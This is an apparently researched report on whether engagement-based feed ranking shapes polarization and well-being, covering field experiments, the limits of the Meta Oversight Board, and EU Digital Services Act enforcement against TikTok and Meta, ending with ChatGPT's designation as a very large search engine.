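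Critics also object to Meta's role. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, Meta was closely involved in shaping the questions and methods, although the company said it had no power to restrict the findings. This involvement doesn't prove manipulation, and Bagchi and colleagues don't allege any.

### How people feel

People feel worse while reading angrier posts, but the effect seems to fade quickly. In the study by Milli and colleagues, readers reported 0.27 standard deviations more anger after ranked tweets than after chronological ones, and slightly more happiness.

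In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and had them install a browser extension that could reorder posts as the page loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four counted as hostile. After three days of observation, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others for a week.

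When asked in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale than their comparison group, and people who saw more rated it about 5 points higher than theirs. Neither difference was detectable in the survey after the experiment. Longer experiments, including a seven-week test on X and a six-month test on three platforms (both described below), have also found no effect on general well-being.

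### What people believe

Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had no significant effect on political knowledge, polarization or other key attitudes. Two other experiments from the same project had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. These users saw less uncivil language and more posts from sources on the other side, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) removed posts by repeat publishers of misinformation for half of nearly 16,000 users and detected no effect on beliefs.

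Experiments on X have found more of an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, without X's involvement. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made users more conservative on current issues, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

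Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. The group that tested this was about three times as large, so a small sample is unlikely to be the reason. The researchers attribute the difference to whom people followed: the ranked feed led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appear in a chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

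Neither switch changed affective polarization, which means disliking the other party and its supporters, but the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues did. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The plausible range for the first figure is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the effect could be tiny, but the results from the two halves of the experiment are consistent. The intervention was much more targeted than a switch to chronological order, since it removed about 91% of the hostile posts people would otherwise have seen.

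Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of redesigned feeds, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They assigned 9,386 people to ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, while another added news from credible sources. Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees.

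With ten main outcomes, a result like this could be due to chance. If none of the feeds had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance test. But Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. The result might also understate the feeds' effects, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones.

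People shown the new feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the feeds that added news or challenged political stereotypes. They spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook but 19 seconds more on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform.

### Why beliefs may stay the same

The simplest explanation is that feeds have little influence on political beliefs, which also come from family, friends, television and decades of experience. Party loyalty may be especially slow to change. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily, which would fit the pattern in the X experiment.

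The changes to the feeds may also have been too small. The experiment with untrustworthy sources removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Nearly 80% of such posts went to 23% of accounts. The study found no effect among the heaviest consumers either, but its estimates for them were less precise.

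Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, the switch showed people more untrustworthy posts, but also less incivility and more posts from moderate friends. If ranking influences people mostly through the accounts it leads them to follow, turning ranking off after years of use would leave much of its effect in place.

### One person's feed and everyone else's

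All these experiments are limited by interference, the effect of one person's treatment on other people's outcomes. People in Twitter's chronological group still read tweets by authors who used the ranked feed and wanted to do well in it. Huszár and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that it made their two groups look more alike.

A person's outcome can be written as Y(own feed, everyone else's feed). Let E stand for engagement-based ranking and C for a chronological feed. An experiment that gives chronological feeds to a few people measures:

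Y(C, E) − Y(E, E)

Someone deciding whether a whole platform should switch needs to know:

Y(C, C) − Y(E, E)

The first comparison changes one person's feed while everyone else's stays almost the same. It therefore leaves out Y(C, C) − Y(C, E), the further effect of removing ranking from everyone else's feed, which includes any change in what authors and publishers write once nobody has a ranked feed.

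In an invented example, nearly everyone has an engagement-based feed, and 40% of the posts that political authors write for those feeds are attacks on opponents. If everyone gets a chronological feed instead, authors gain less from attacks, and the share falls to 20%. Suppose that readers with either kind of feed see attacks in the same proportion as authors write them, and that a reader's dislike of the other party is 30 points plus half the percentage of attacks in their feed.

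| Reader's own feed | Everyone else's feed | Attacks among political posts | Reader's dislike of the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement-based | Engagement-based | 40% | 50 |
| Chronological | Engagement-based | 40% | 50 |
| Chronological | Chronological | 20% | 40 |

An experiment on 10,000 of the platform's 200 million users would compare the first two rows and correctly find no effect, even though switching all 200 million would lower dislike by 10 points. Recruiting 100,000 people instead would make the estimate of zero more precise, but the experiment would still compare the same two rows. Facebook's internal test without ranking had the same limitation.

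Political parties told Facebook that they had become more negative to suit its ranking. Stray and colleagues expect that their feeds would reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them, partly because people would also adapt what they post to those feeds.

But sceptics can fairly reply that these are only expectations until someone measures the missed effect. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss a null result about ranking by saying the experiment left out the part that does harm. The missed effect could also be a benefit of ranking. Chronological feeds reward people who post often, so if everyone had one, authors might publish more and worse posts. One of the researchers on the 2020 studies, quoted in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, said the results don't rule out that social media created polarization in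 the past, but that regulating it won't be "a silver bullet".

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that reviews put too much trust in randomized trials when the question is about a whole society. It proposes combining trials with observational evidence, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. This seems sensible, but observational studies cannot easily separate the effects of ranking from those of everything else that changes at the same time.

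### Experiments on whole communities

A platform could measure much of the missing effect by randomizing regions instead of individuals. It would switch everyone in some regions to a new feed, leave the other regions on the old one, and compare what people write and believe. A more informative version would vary the share of people who switch, say 10% in some regions and 90% in others. Any difference between the people who kept the old feed in each group of regions would then come from what the people around them were using.

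Experiments that randomize whole regions need far more participants than those that randomize individuals, because people in the same region resemble one another. If researchers survey m people in each region and the correlation between people in the same region is ρ, they need about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many respondents. With 50 regions, 1,000 respondents in each and a correlation of only 0.01, that factor is about 11, so the 50,000 answers would give about as much information as 4,550 independent ones. A local scandal or a factory closure could also affect a whole region at once.

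Posts cross regional borders too. A national party writes for the whole country, so it has little reason to change its tone when only three provinces have a new feed. To measure how parties respond, a platform might have to randomly assign whole countries to different feeds, and few countries are similar enough to compare. It could instead randomize groups of users who mostly follow one another, but national politicians would have followers in nearly every group. A platform also can't realistically ask everyone in a region to consent to an experiment.

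A platform could run a smaller test on randomly chosen authors. It could tell them that comments will no longer help their posts rank, apply that rule for several months, and check whether they write fewer attacks than other authors. This would show whether ranking changes what people write, but testing whether readers' beliefs then change would still require one of the larger experiments.

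## What could the Meta Oversight Board reach by deciding cases about posts?

Only the platforms can run experiments on whole communities, so outsiders who want to study or change ranking need some power over the companies. Meta gave limited power of this kind to the Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who review its moderation decisions. Meta announced the Board in 2018, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. The Board can order Meta to restore or remove a post, but on most other matters, including ranking, it can only advise.

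### What the Board can order

Under the Oversight Board's charter, the person who wrote a post, or someone who reported it to Meta, can bring a case after exhausting Meta's own appeals (Oversight Board, 2023). Meta can also refer cases, and the Board chooses which ones to hear. Under its bylaws, a panel of five members hears a standard case and aims to decide it within 90 days (Oversight Board, 2025).

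Meta must carry out the decision within seven days unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it has the capacity. The Board often adds recommendations, and Meta can ask the Board for a policy advisory opinion, a broader report on Meta's rules. Meta must answer recommendations publicly within 60 days but doesn't have to follow them.

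| Question | What the Board can do |
|---|---|
| Should this post stay up? | Order Meta to restore or remove it |
| Should it carry a warning screen? | Order Meta to keep or drop the screen |
| Should Meta rewrite the rule? | Recommend it |
| How many people did the feed show the post to? | Ask, but Meta may decline to answer |
| Should comments count for less in ranking? | Recommend it at most |

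A ranking system orders posts separately for each viewer, so it produces no single decision that a user could appeal. The Board also can't extend its own powers, because the charter limits it to those listed and Meta has to agree to any amendment. But Meta could let the Board rule on demotions without an amendment, because the charter already allows Meta to refer questions that go beyond keeping or removing a post and to offer the Board other remedies.

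### The News Feed question in the Trump case

On 6 January 2021, as a crowd stormed the US Capitol, Facebook removed two of Donald Trump's posts for praising the rioters. It then suspended him indefinitely and asked the Board to review the decision. The Knight First Amendment Institute urged the Board to wait until Facebook had commissioned an independent study of how its design decisions might have contributed to the attack (*Knight Institute Responds to Oversight Board's Decision*).

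The Board ruled in May without such a study, but it had asked about the design. According to its *Case decision 2021-001-FB-FBR*, the Board asked Facebook 46 questions, of which Facebook refused to answer seven and answered two only in part. The refused questions included how the News Feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, and whether Facebook had studied, or planned to study, that effect in relation to the attack.

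Facebook gave one list of grounds for all its refusals: the information wasn't reasonably required, wasn't technically feasible to provide, was covered by legal privilege, "and/or" raised legal, privacy or safety concerns. So nobody outside Facebook can tell which ground applied to the News Feed question. The question was relevant because Facebook justified the suspension by the risk that Trump's presence on its platforms would contribute to more violence, and that risk depends partly on how widely Facebook showed his posts. It would have been irrelevant if the case had been only about whether the two posts praised the rioters, since that doesn't depend on how many people saw them.

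The Board upheld the suspension but objected to its indefinite length. Its bylaws still let Meta refuse information on the same grounds.

### Cross-check

Facebook did answer a question about whether Trump's account had received special treatment, and its answer included a description of cross-check. Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) describes this as a programme to avoid wrongly removing posts. When Meta's systems flag an ordinary user's post for breaking a rule, Meta usually removes it at once. If the author is on a cross-check list, the post stays up while more people review it.

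The Board asked Facebook in May 2021 to explain the programme and report its error rates. That September The Wall Street Journal described it in much more detail, using documents from Frances Haugen. The Board called on Meta to be open about the programme, and Meta soon requested an advisory opinion. The Board accepted the request in October, but complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". It asked Meta 74 questions and got full answers to 58, about the same proportion as in the Trump case.

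The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, found that Meta had chosen many of the users the program protected for business reasons. Reviews took more than five days on average, so posts that Meta had already identified as breaking its rules stayed up while spreading fastest. Meta couldn't show that the extra reviews made its decisions more accurate. About a third of the content in the program couldn't be appealed to the Board.

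The Board made 32 recommendations, including that Meta hide the most harmful posts during review and hire enough reviewers to keep up. Meta later reported that for 90% of the tasks in its cross-check queues, resolution time fell by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. A cut of that size would shorten a five-day review to about five hours.

This changed a system, and it reduced people's exposure to many posts that the Board never saw. But it affected only posts that Meta suspected of breaking a rule. The Board also needed a leak, because the Trump case had revealed that cross-check existed but not how it worked in practice.

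### What one case can expose

The best defence of the Board's method is that one wrongly removed post can reveal a fault affecting thousands of others. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have found to break the rules, and its software can delete every matching copy. In 2022 the Board took up a case about a cartoon of police violence in Colombia that a reviewer had added to a bank by mistake. If Meta had restored only the copy in that case, the software could have gone on deleting the others. The Board recommended that Meta recheck bank entries when many users win appeals, and Meta set up a team and a detection tool to find such mistakes sooner.

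The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, gives other examples. After a 2021 case about breast cancer posts, Meta introduced a classifier that sent an extra 1,000 such posts to human reviewers over 28 days in 2023, instead of removing them. The Board also found that the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", accounted for more removals than any other word. After Meta relaxed its policy, the daily number of posts with the word and over 50,000 views rose by 19.5%, though events in the news may explain part of the increase.

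Meta had responded to 326 Board recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). The Board reports that Meta has implemented 75% of its recommendations. Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that this figure includes recommendations adopted only in part.

That is a good record for an advisory body, but a clearer notification counts as much as a redesigned system in that figure. The Board also chooses its recommendations and may favor ones Meta is likely to accept. Meta and the Board keep separate counts, and the standards for calling a recommendation complete can be loose. For example, one recommendation asked Meta to report on restrictions such as those on pages and groups, and Meta declared it complete because its reports for regulators already covered the subject.

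None of the successes in the five-year report concerns the order of posts in a feed. The closest is an election framework that includes reducing the spread of misinformation, but the Board had not yet seen the framework in use. In its annual report for 2023, the Oversight Board (2024) said it was "interested in exploring" demoted content. In *What We're Working on Next*, Carozza (2026) says the Board's plans for 2026 include the use of AI to "detect, rank and enforce".

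This gap is partly due to how cases reach the Board. The Colombian user knew that Meta had deleted the cartoon and could appeal the deletion. A teenager who sees 900 permitted posts about hopelessness in a month could report one and appeal if Meta left it up, but the Board would probably agree with Meta about that post.

### Can cases govern a system?

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that deciding individual cases can't reach the choices that matter most, which a company makes "upstream" of any case, when it designs the system. Giving users more appeals therefore produces "accountability theatre". In her view, moderation is like running a large administration, because platforms make so many decisions so quickly. She says lawmakers and academics instead picture a kind of court, which applies rules to one post after another and hears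 appeals. Douek wants regulation to address the design choices instead of adding appeals.

The figures support her point about scale. When the Board began studying cross-check, Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, or roughly 1,160 a second. The Board has made about 200 decisions since 2021, as many as Meta's enforcement attempts in about a fifth of a second.

One decision can still change many others, as the cartoon case did. A harder problem than scale is that any system this large makes mistakes, and a single mistake doesn't show that the company should have designed it differently. Suppose a classifier with a low removal threshold wrongly deletes 10,000 innocent posts a day and leaves up 5,000 hateful ones. With a higher threshold, it deletes 4,000 innocent posts and leaves up 12,000 hateful ones. The Board could find a wronged user at either threshold, but it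 would need error rates to tell which threshold is better. After a case about wrongly removed posts on abortion, the Board asked Meta to publish its accuracy data, but Meta has not done so.

Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, replied in 2023 with *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, in which she accuses Douek of attacking a position that nobody holds. Douek bases her "standard picture" on eight works without explaining why she chose them. Klonick, who wrote one of them, says none describes moderation so crudely. Scholars had been treating moderation as a complex system for two decades. Klonick thinks the media and lawmakers are more to blame for the attention paid to a few famous posts.

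Klonick also objects that Douek hardly defines "systems thinking". She borrows a definition in which a complex system consists of parts and their connections, and its overall properties are hard to infer from the parts. Individual decisions are among those parts, so studying the system can't mean ignoring them. She fears that presenting the two approaches as alternatives could undo the protections users have won, and she is wary of Douek's proposal for a government agency to oversee moderation.

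Klonick seems to be right about the literature, but this part of her reply is about who held the mistaken picture of moderation, not whether case-by-case review works. Douek's criticism would apply to the Board even if no scholar had described moderation as a court, because Meta built the Board to work much like one. Appeals still have value if the criticism is right, because people whose posts Meta wrongly deleted want them back.

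Klonick's demand for a definition is more useful, because people call different problems "systemic". The cartoon was one error that software copied, and a case is a good way to find such an error. A badly chosen threshold shows up only in statistics, though a case can give the Board a reason to ask for them. A feed can also do harm when Meta has judged every post correctly. An appeals body has almost no way to discover that harm, because it involves no mistaken decision.

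### Accounts, deepfakes and chatbots

After Meta loosened its rules in January 2025, the Board could still overrule the company on particular posts but could not restore the old rules. Meta later asked for the Board's opinion on extending Community Notes beyond the United States, but here too the Board could only advise.

The Board has since begun to review penalties on whole accounts. Its co-chair Paolo Carozza said it had discussed this with Meta for "well over a year", according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025). Its first such review raised "serious questions" about due process, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). These reviews go further than judging a single post because an account penalty can reflect a person's history, but they still concern what the person published, not what their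 feed showed them.

The Board has also commented on Meta's conduct outside the cases it decides. In October 2026 its co-chairs issued a statement about Meta's handling of Brazil's elections and of the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against Trump (Oversight Board, 2026). Meta blamed technical glitches for the removals, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026).

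The Board's recent decisions on AI concern posts made with AI tools. In September 2026 it ordered Facebook to remove deepfakes (realistic fake videos) of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner. It also made nine recommendations and called Meta's rules fundamentally inadequate (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The Board's essay on fake war footage, *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* (2026), argues that the companies' "engagement-driven business model" helps to sustain such material. The essay criticizes the system behind the posts, but the Board has no power to order changes to that system.

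Some Board members want similar oversight for AI assistants. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel objects that Anthropic's document on how its assistant should behave gives users no rights, appeals or outside review. Yoshino and Lemos propose independent bodies to decide specific cases at AI companies and publish their reasons. Carozza told Engadget that the Board had held "really preliminary" talks with other companies, but by April 2026 Meta had "thus far declined" to proceed, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*.

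The Board's future is uncertain too. In May 2026 Meta committed money to keep it running through 2028 (Carozza, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). But Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* (2026) reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding and told members it might stop paying after 2028.

A similar body for chatbots could identify a dangerous answer, and sometimes the fault that caused the same answer in thousands of conversations. Nossel also wants users to be able to contest "patterns of error", which would require records of many conversations. The overseers would need the power to make the company hand over those records. The Board had no such power when it asked about the News Feed.

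## How did EU law move from removing posts to assessing the whole service?

Meta could decline to tell its Oversight Board how the News Feed had affected the visibility of Donald Trump's posts. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can demand such information from a platform and fine it for withholding an answer. The 2022 law also requires the largest online services to look for and reduce harms that their design may cause, even if every post is legal.

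### Liability for a known illegal post

The EU's earlier approach, known as notice and takedown, dates from its Electronic Commerce Directive of 2000. A company that stored users' posts wasn't liable for an illegal one if it didn't know about it. Once it knew, often because someone had sent a notice, it had to remove the post quickly or lose this protection. Governments couldn't require companies to monitor everything their users posted.

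Suppose someone posts a death threat and the victim reports it the next day. The platform isn't liable before the report, but it may be if the threat is still up a week later. This gives platforms a reason to deal with threats they know about. It doesn't help a teenager whose feed contains 900 permitted posts about hopelessness, because she has nothing illegal to report.

The DSA keeps the old rule and adds procedures to it. Platforms must make illegal posts easy to report, explain their removals and hear complaints from authors. The Commission still enforces these duties. In October 2025 it raised concerns about how Facebook and Instagram handled reports and complaints. It made Meta's promised improvements legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA*.

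### A yearly cycle for the largest services

The DSA's newer duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. They concern systemic risks, meaning risks to society, rights or well-being that stem from the design, functioning or use of these services. The law's list includes the spread of illegal content and negative effects on elections, fundamental rights, minors and mental well-being.

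| Article | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 34 | Assess its systemic risks at least once a year, including those its recommender system creates or worsens |
| 35 | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| 37 | Pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't profile the user, which means predicting her interests from her personal data |
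| 40 | Give data to regulators and to approved researchers |

A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

In the teenager's case, Article 34 would require the platform to assess whether its ranking tends to fill some users' feeds with one distressing theme. If it does, Article 35 requires the platform to act, and the auditor checks whether it has. All 900 posts could stay online. Article 38 would let her switch to a feed that doesn't follow her interests, but only if she looks for the setting.

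Article 40 could give researchers the kind of information that the UN investigators in Myanmar lacked about Facebook's algorithms. Approved researchers can request internal data to study a systemic risk or the measures against it, and others may collect publicly accessible data (Vermeulen and Lemoine 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). But in October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that researchers' access to data wasn't working well at TikTok and other platforms (Stroebele Romero 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*).

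### Three preliminary findings about feeds

In 2026 the Commission issued three findings about how feeds work. All are preliminary, so the company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether it broke the law.

The first, in February, concerned features of TikTok that the Commission considers addictive. The Commission said infinite scroll, which keeps loading new videos, could push people into "autopilot mode", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission) suggested switching off infinite scroll over time, adding effective screen-time breaks and adapting the recommender system. The Commission also doubted that parental controls would solve the problem, since parents need time and skill to set them up. TikTok called the findings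 "categorically false and entirely meritless".

In July the Commission made a similar finding about infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations on Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). Euronews's *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that the Commission found Meta hadn't done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health, including that of children. Meta has the same right of reply as TikTok.

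Those two findings were largely about how long people stay, while the third, on 6 November, was about what TikTok shows them. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects to what it calls the "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of one type of video the more a user interacts with it, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers that TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor took effective measures against it.

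Officials told reporters that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender and that, to their knowledge, nobody else had either (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos and "SkinnyTok", a trend about being thin. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and also obtained internal documents. One official said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm.

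The Commission also assessed TikTok's existing remedies. It found that "dispersion", a method of breaking up runs of similar videos, was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works, and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

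Research on cumulative exposure hasn't settled whether repeatedly seeing the same theme makes people ill, but the Commission doesn't have to prove that it does. Article 34 covers foreseeable harm as well as actual harm, so TikTok could break the law by failing to investigate a plausible risk, even if it later turned out to be small.

### Ranking without viewing time

The Commission's suggested changes concern how the feed itself works. It wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. These are examples of how TikTok could comply, and the Commission has not yet ordered any of them. According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the "not interested" button may fail because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a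 user's request to see less.

For example, a hypothetical feed might score each video by the number of seconds the user will probably watch, minus 5 for every time she pressed "not interested" on that theme in the past week. She tends to watch dieting videos for 30 seconds and cooking videos for 20. After she presses "not interested" once on dieting, dieting videos still rank first, 25 to 20. After three presses, their score drops to 15 and cooking videos rank first, but a week later the presses no longer count and the dieting score returns to 30.

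If the feed ignored viewing time, it would no longer show people more of something because they had paused on it in horror. But likes, shares and comments would still count, so the change would most help people who watch distressing videos without reacting to them. Molly Russell had saved, shared or liked such posts, so the feed would still have had plenty of signals to use.

The change would probably also make the feed less accurate for people with harmless tastes, because users like or comment on far fewer videos than they watch. TikTok therefore has a commercial reason to resist. A Commission spokesman acknowledged this when he said TikTok must change its business model in Europe.

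The Commission also proposed a new law in September 2026, the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. Its effect will depend largely on how "solely" is interpreted, since a platform might try to comply by adding the answers to one survey question to its formula and giving them a tiny weight.

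### How long a decision takes

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not turned any of the three findings into a final decision. Its most recent step against Meta, on 3 December, was another preliminary finding, about scam advertisements. It opened the TikTok case more than two years ago, and the law sets no firm deadline for finishing it. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts five preliminary findings against TikTok, none with far-reaching consequences so far, and argues that the Commission could already intervene.

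The Commission says it wants to fix the problem rather than punish TikTok, which it describes as cooperative. A case can end with binding promises, as Meta's did over complaints and TikTok's did over advertising transparency in December 2025. Fines have been well below the limit of 6% of annual revenue, including the €120 million that the Commission fined X in the same month. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would put its limit at about $11 billion. The threat of a fine that large may be enough to get an agreement, but reaching one takes years, and users keep the existing feed in the meantime.

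### How TikTok rated its own risks

Under the DSA, a company writes the first assessment of its own risks and publishes a version of the report. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined TikTok's report for 2025. In that report TikTok acknowledges, much as it had in 2021, that repeatedly viewing what it now calls "Concentrated Content" may do harm even when the videos follow the rules.

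The report is much weaker on the size of the risk. TikTok gives a single set of ratings to its "Online Engagement Risks" category, which covers minors and adults and includes long sessions, comparison with others and dangerous challenges as well as repetition. It rates severity as "Medium-High", probability as "Likely", and overall risk as "Medium-High" before countermeasures and "Medium" after them. If TikTok had nearly eliminated dangerous challenges and done nothing about repetition, the combined rating could have fallen in the same way.

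Isola's best criticism is that the evidence for that drop can't show whether dispersion works. The "Medium" rating draws on how many videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, but dispersion deals with videos that TikTok doesn't remove. The report doesn't specify how much repetition dispersion allows. It states only that TikTok "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

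TikTok has probably had better evidence. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repeated exposure. If TikTok assigned the group at random and recorded how users fared, the comparison might also show whether the changes helped them.

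A useful risk report would include numbers such as the share of teenage TikTok accounts for which one sensitive theme made up over 10% of the videos in a month, with and without dispersion. If the share were 2% without dispersion and 1.9% with it, the measure could hardly be called effective, regardless of its rating.

An auditor checks each company's work, and the Commission can reject it. But the company pays the auditor, and an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedure even if the procedure measures the wrong thing. An annual report may also change little. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta's first four yearly reports identified the risk from scam advertisements, but the risk stayed largely the same throughout. The reports did leave a record that the Commission could use against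 Meta.

### How much repetition is too much?

The DSA names the risks but doesn't set thresholds. It doesn't specify whether ten sad videos in a row are a systemic risk, or a hundred, or whether the answer is different for a 14-year-old. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, praises the law's attention to design but criticizes it for leaving regulators to prove a breach without clear enough standards. She wants binding rules for platform design, with companies having to prove that they comply.

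Some vagueness can be justified. A feed could get around a rule of "no more than five similar videos in a row" by showing five, inserting an unrelated clip and showing five more. Platforms also change faster than legislators can rewrite a list of banned features. But under a vague standard, a company may learn what was required only when the Commission says it has failed to comply. That uncertainty helps TikTok argue that its measures were reasonable. It also leaves smaller rivals less sure which measures to copy.

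The Commission has added to the uncertainty by keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't tune their feeds to pass the tests. The secrecy is sensible, and TikTok can examine the case file. But outsiders can't yet judge whether the 20,000 videos were a fair sample, or know how investigators decided that two videos belonged to the same theme. The Commission could publish its definitions and overall results after the case without revealing which test accounts it will use next time.

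### Pressure on lawful speech

The US government has called the EU's campaign against large technology companies censorship and threatened tariffs, according to Pakistan Today's *TikTok charged for breaching EU rules with app's addictive features* (2026). EU officials stress that the TikTok case isn't about removing content. They're right, but if a regulator presses a platform to show lawful videos less often, the people who made those videos can still lose viewers.

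How serious this is depends on the remedy. To disperse videos about eating disorders, TikTok needs a classifier that recognizes the subject, and the classifier may group someone describing her recovery with someone promoting starvation. Dispersion also targets a topic that the authorities have singled out. The Commission's more radical proposal, ignoring viewing time, would affect football and cookery videos as much as dieting videos, so neither TikTok nor the Commission would have to decide which subjects are harmful. On this point, the proposal seems safer for speech than stronger dispersion.

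The DSA also lists harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, as a systemic risk. In principle, a platform that suppresses too many lawful posts also fails its duties. But every accusation in the 2026 findings on TikTok and Meta is that the company did too little, so a cautious company has more reason to hide too many posts than too few.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU is about to apply these duties to an AI assistant. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and its maker, OpenAI, has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation.

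The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". ChatGPT can do this, but it often answers without searching the web, and the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that only some of ChatGPT's EU users use search. The designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, so it is unclear how far the duties extend to ordinary chat.

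Article 34 requires a company to assess its service and "related systems", and the answer may depend on whether chat is such a system. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that it is. In its favour, people use both functions in the same conversation and may not notice when ChatGPT switches between them. But a function doesn't automatically come under the rules because it is in the same app. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, for instance, and not for its messaging service.

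Suppose someone talks to ChatGPT about loneliness every day for two months, and ChatGPT searches the web in 30 of their 600 exchanges. If the law's duties cover only search, OpenAI could assess those 30 answers and ignore the other 570, along with any change in the user over the two months. If chat counts as a related system, OpenAI would have to consider whether the conversations as a whole might harm the user, because the law lists harm to mental well-being as a risk.

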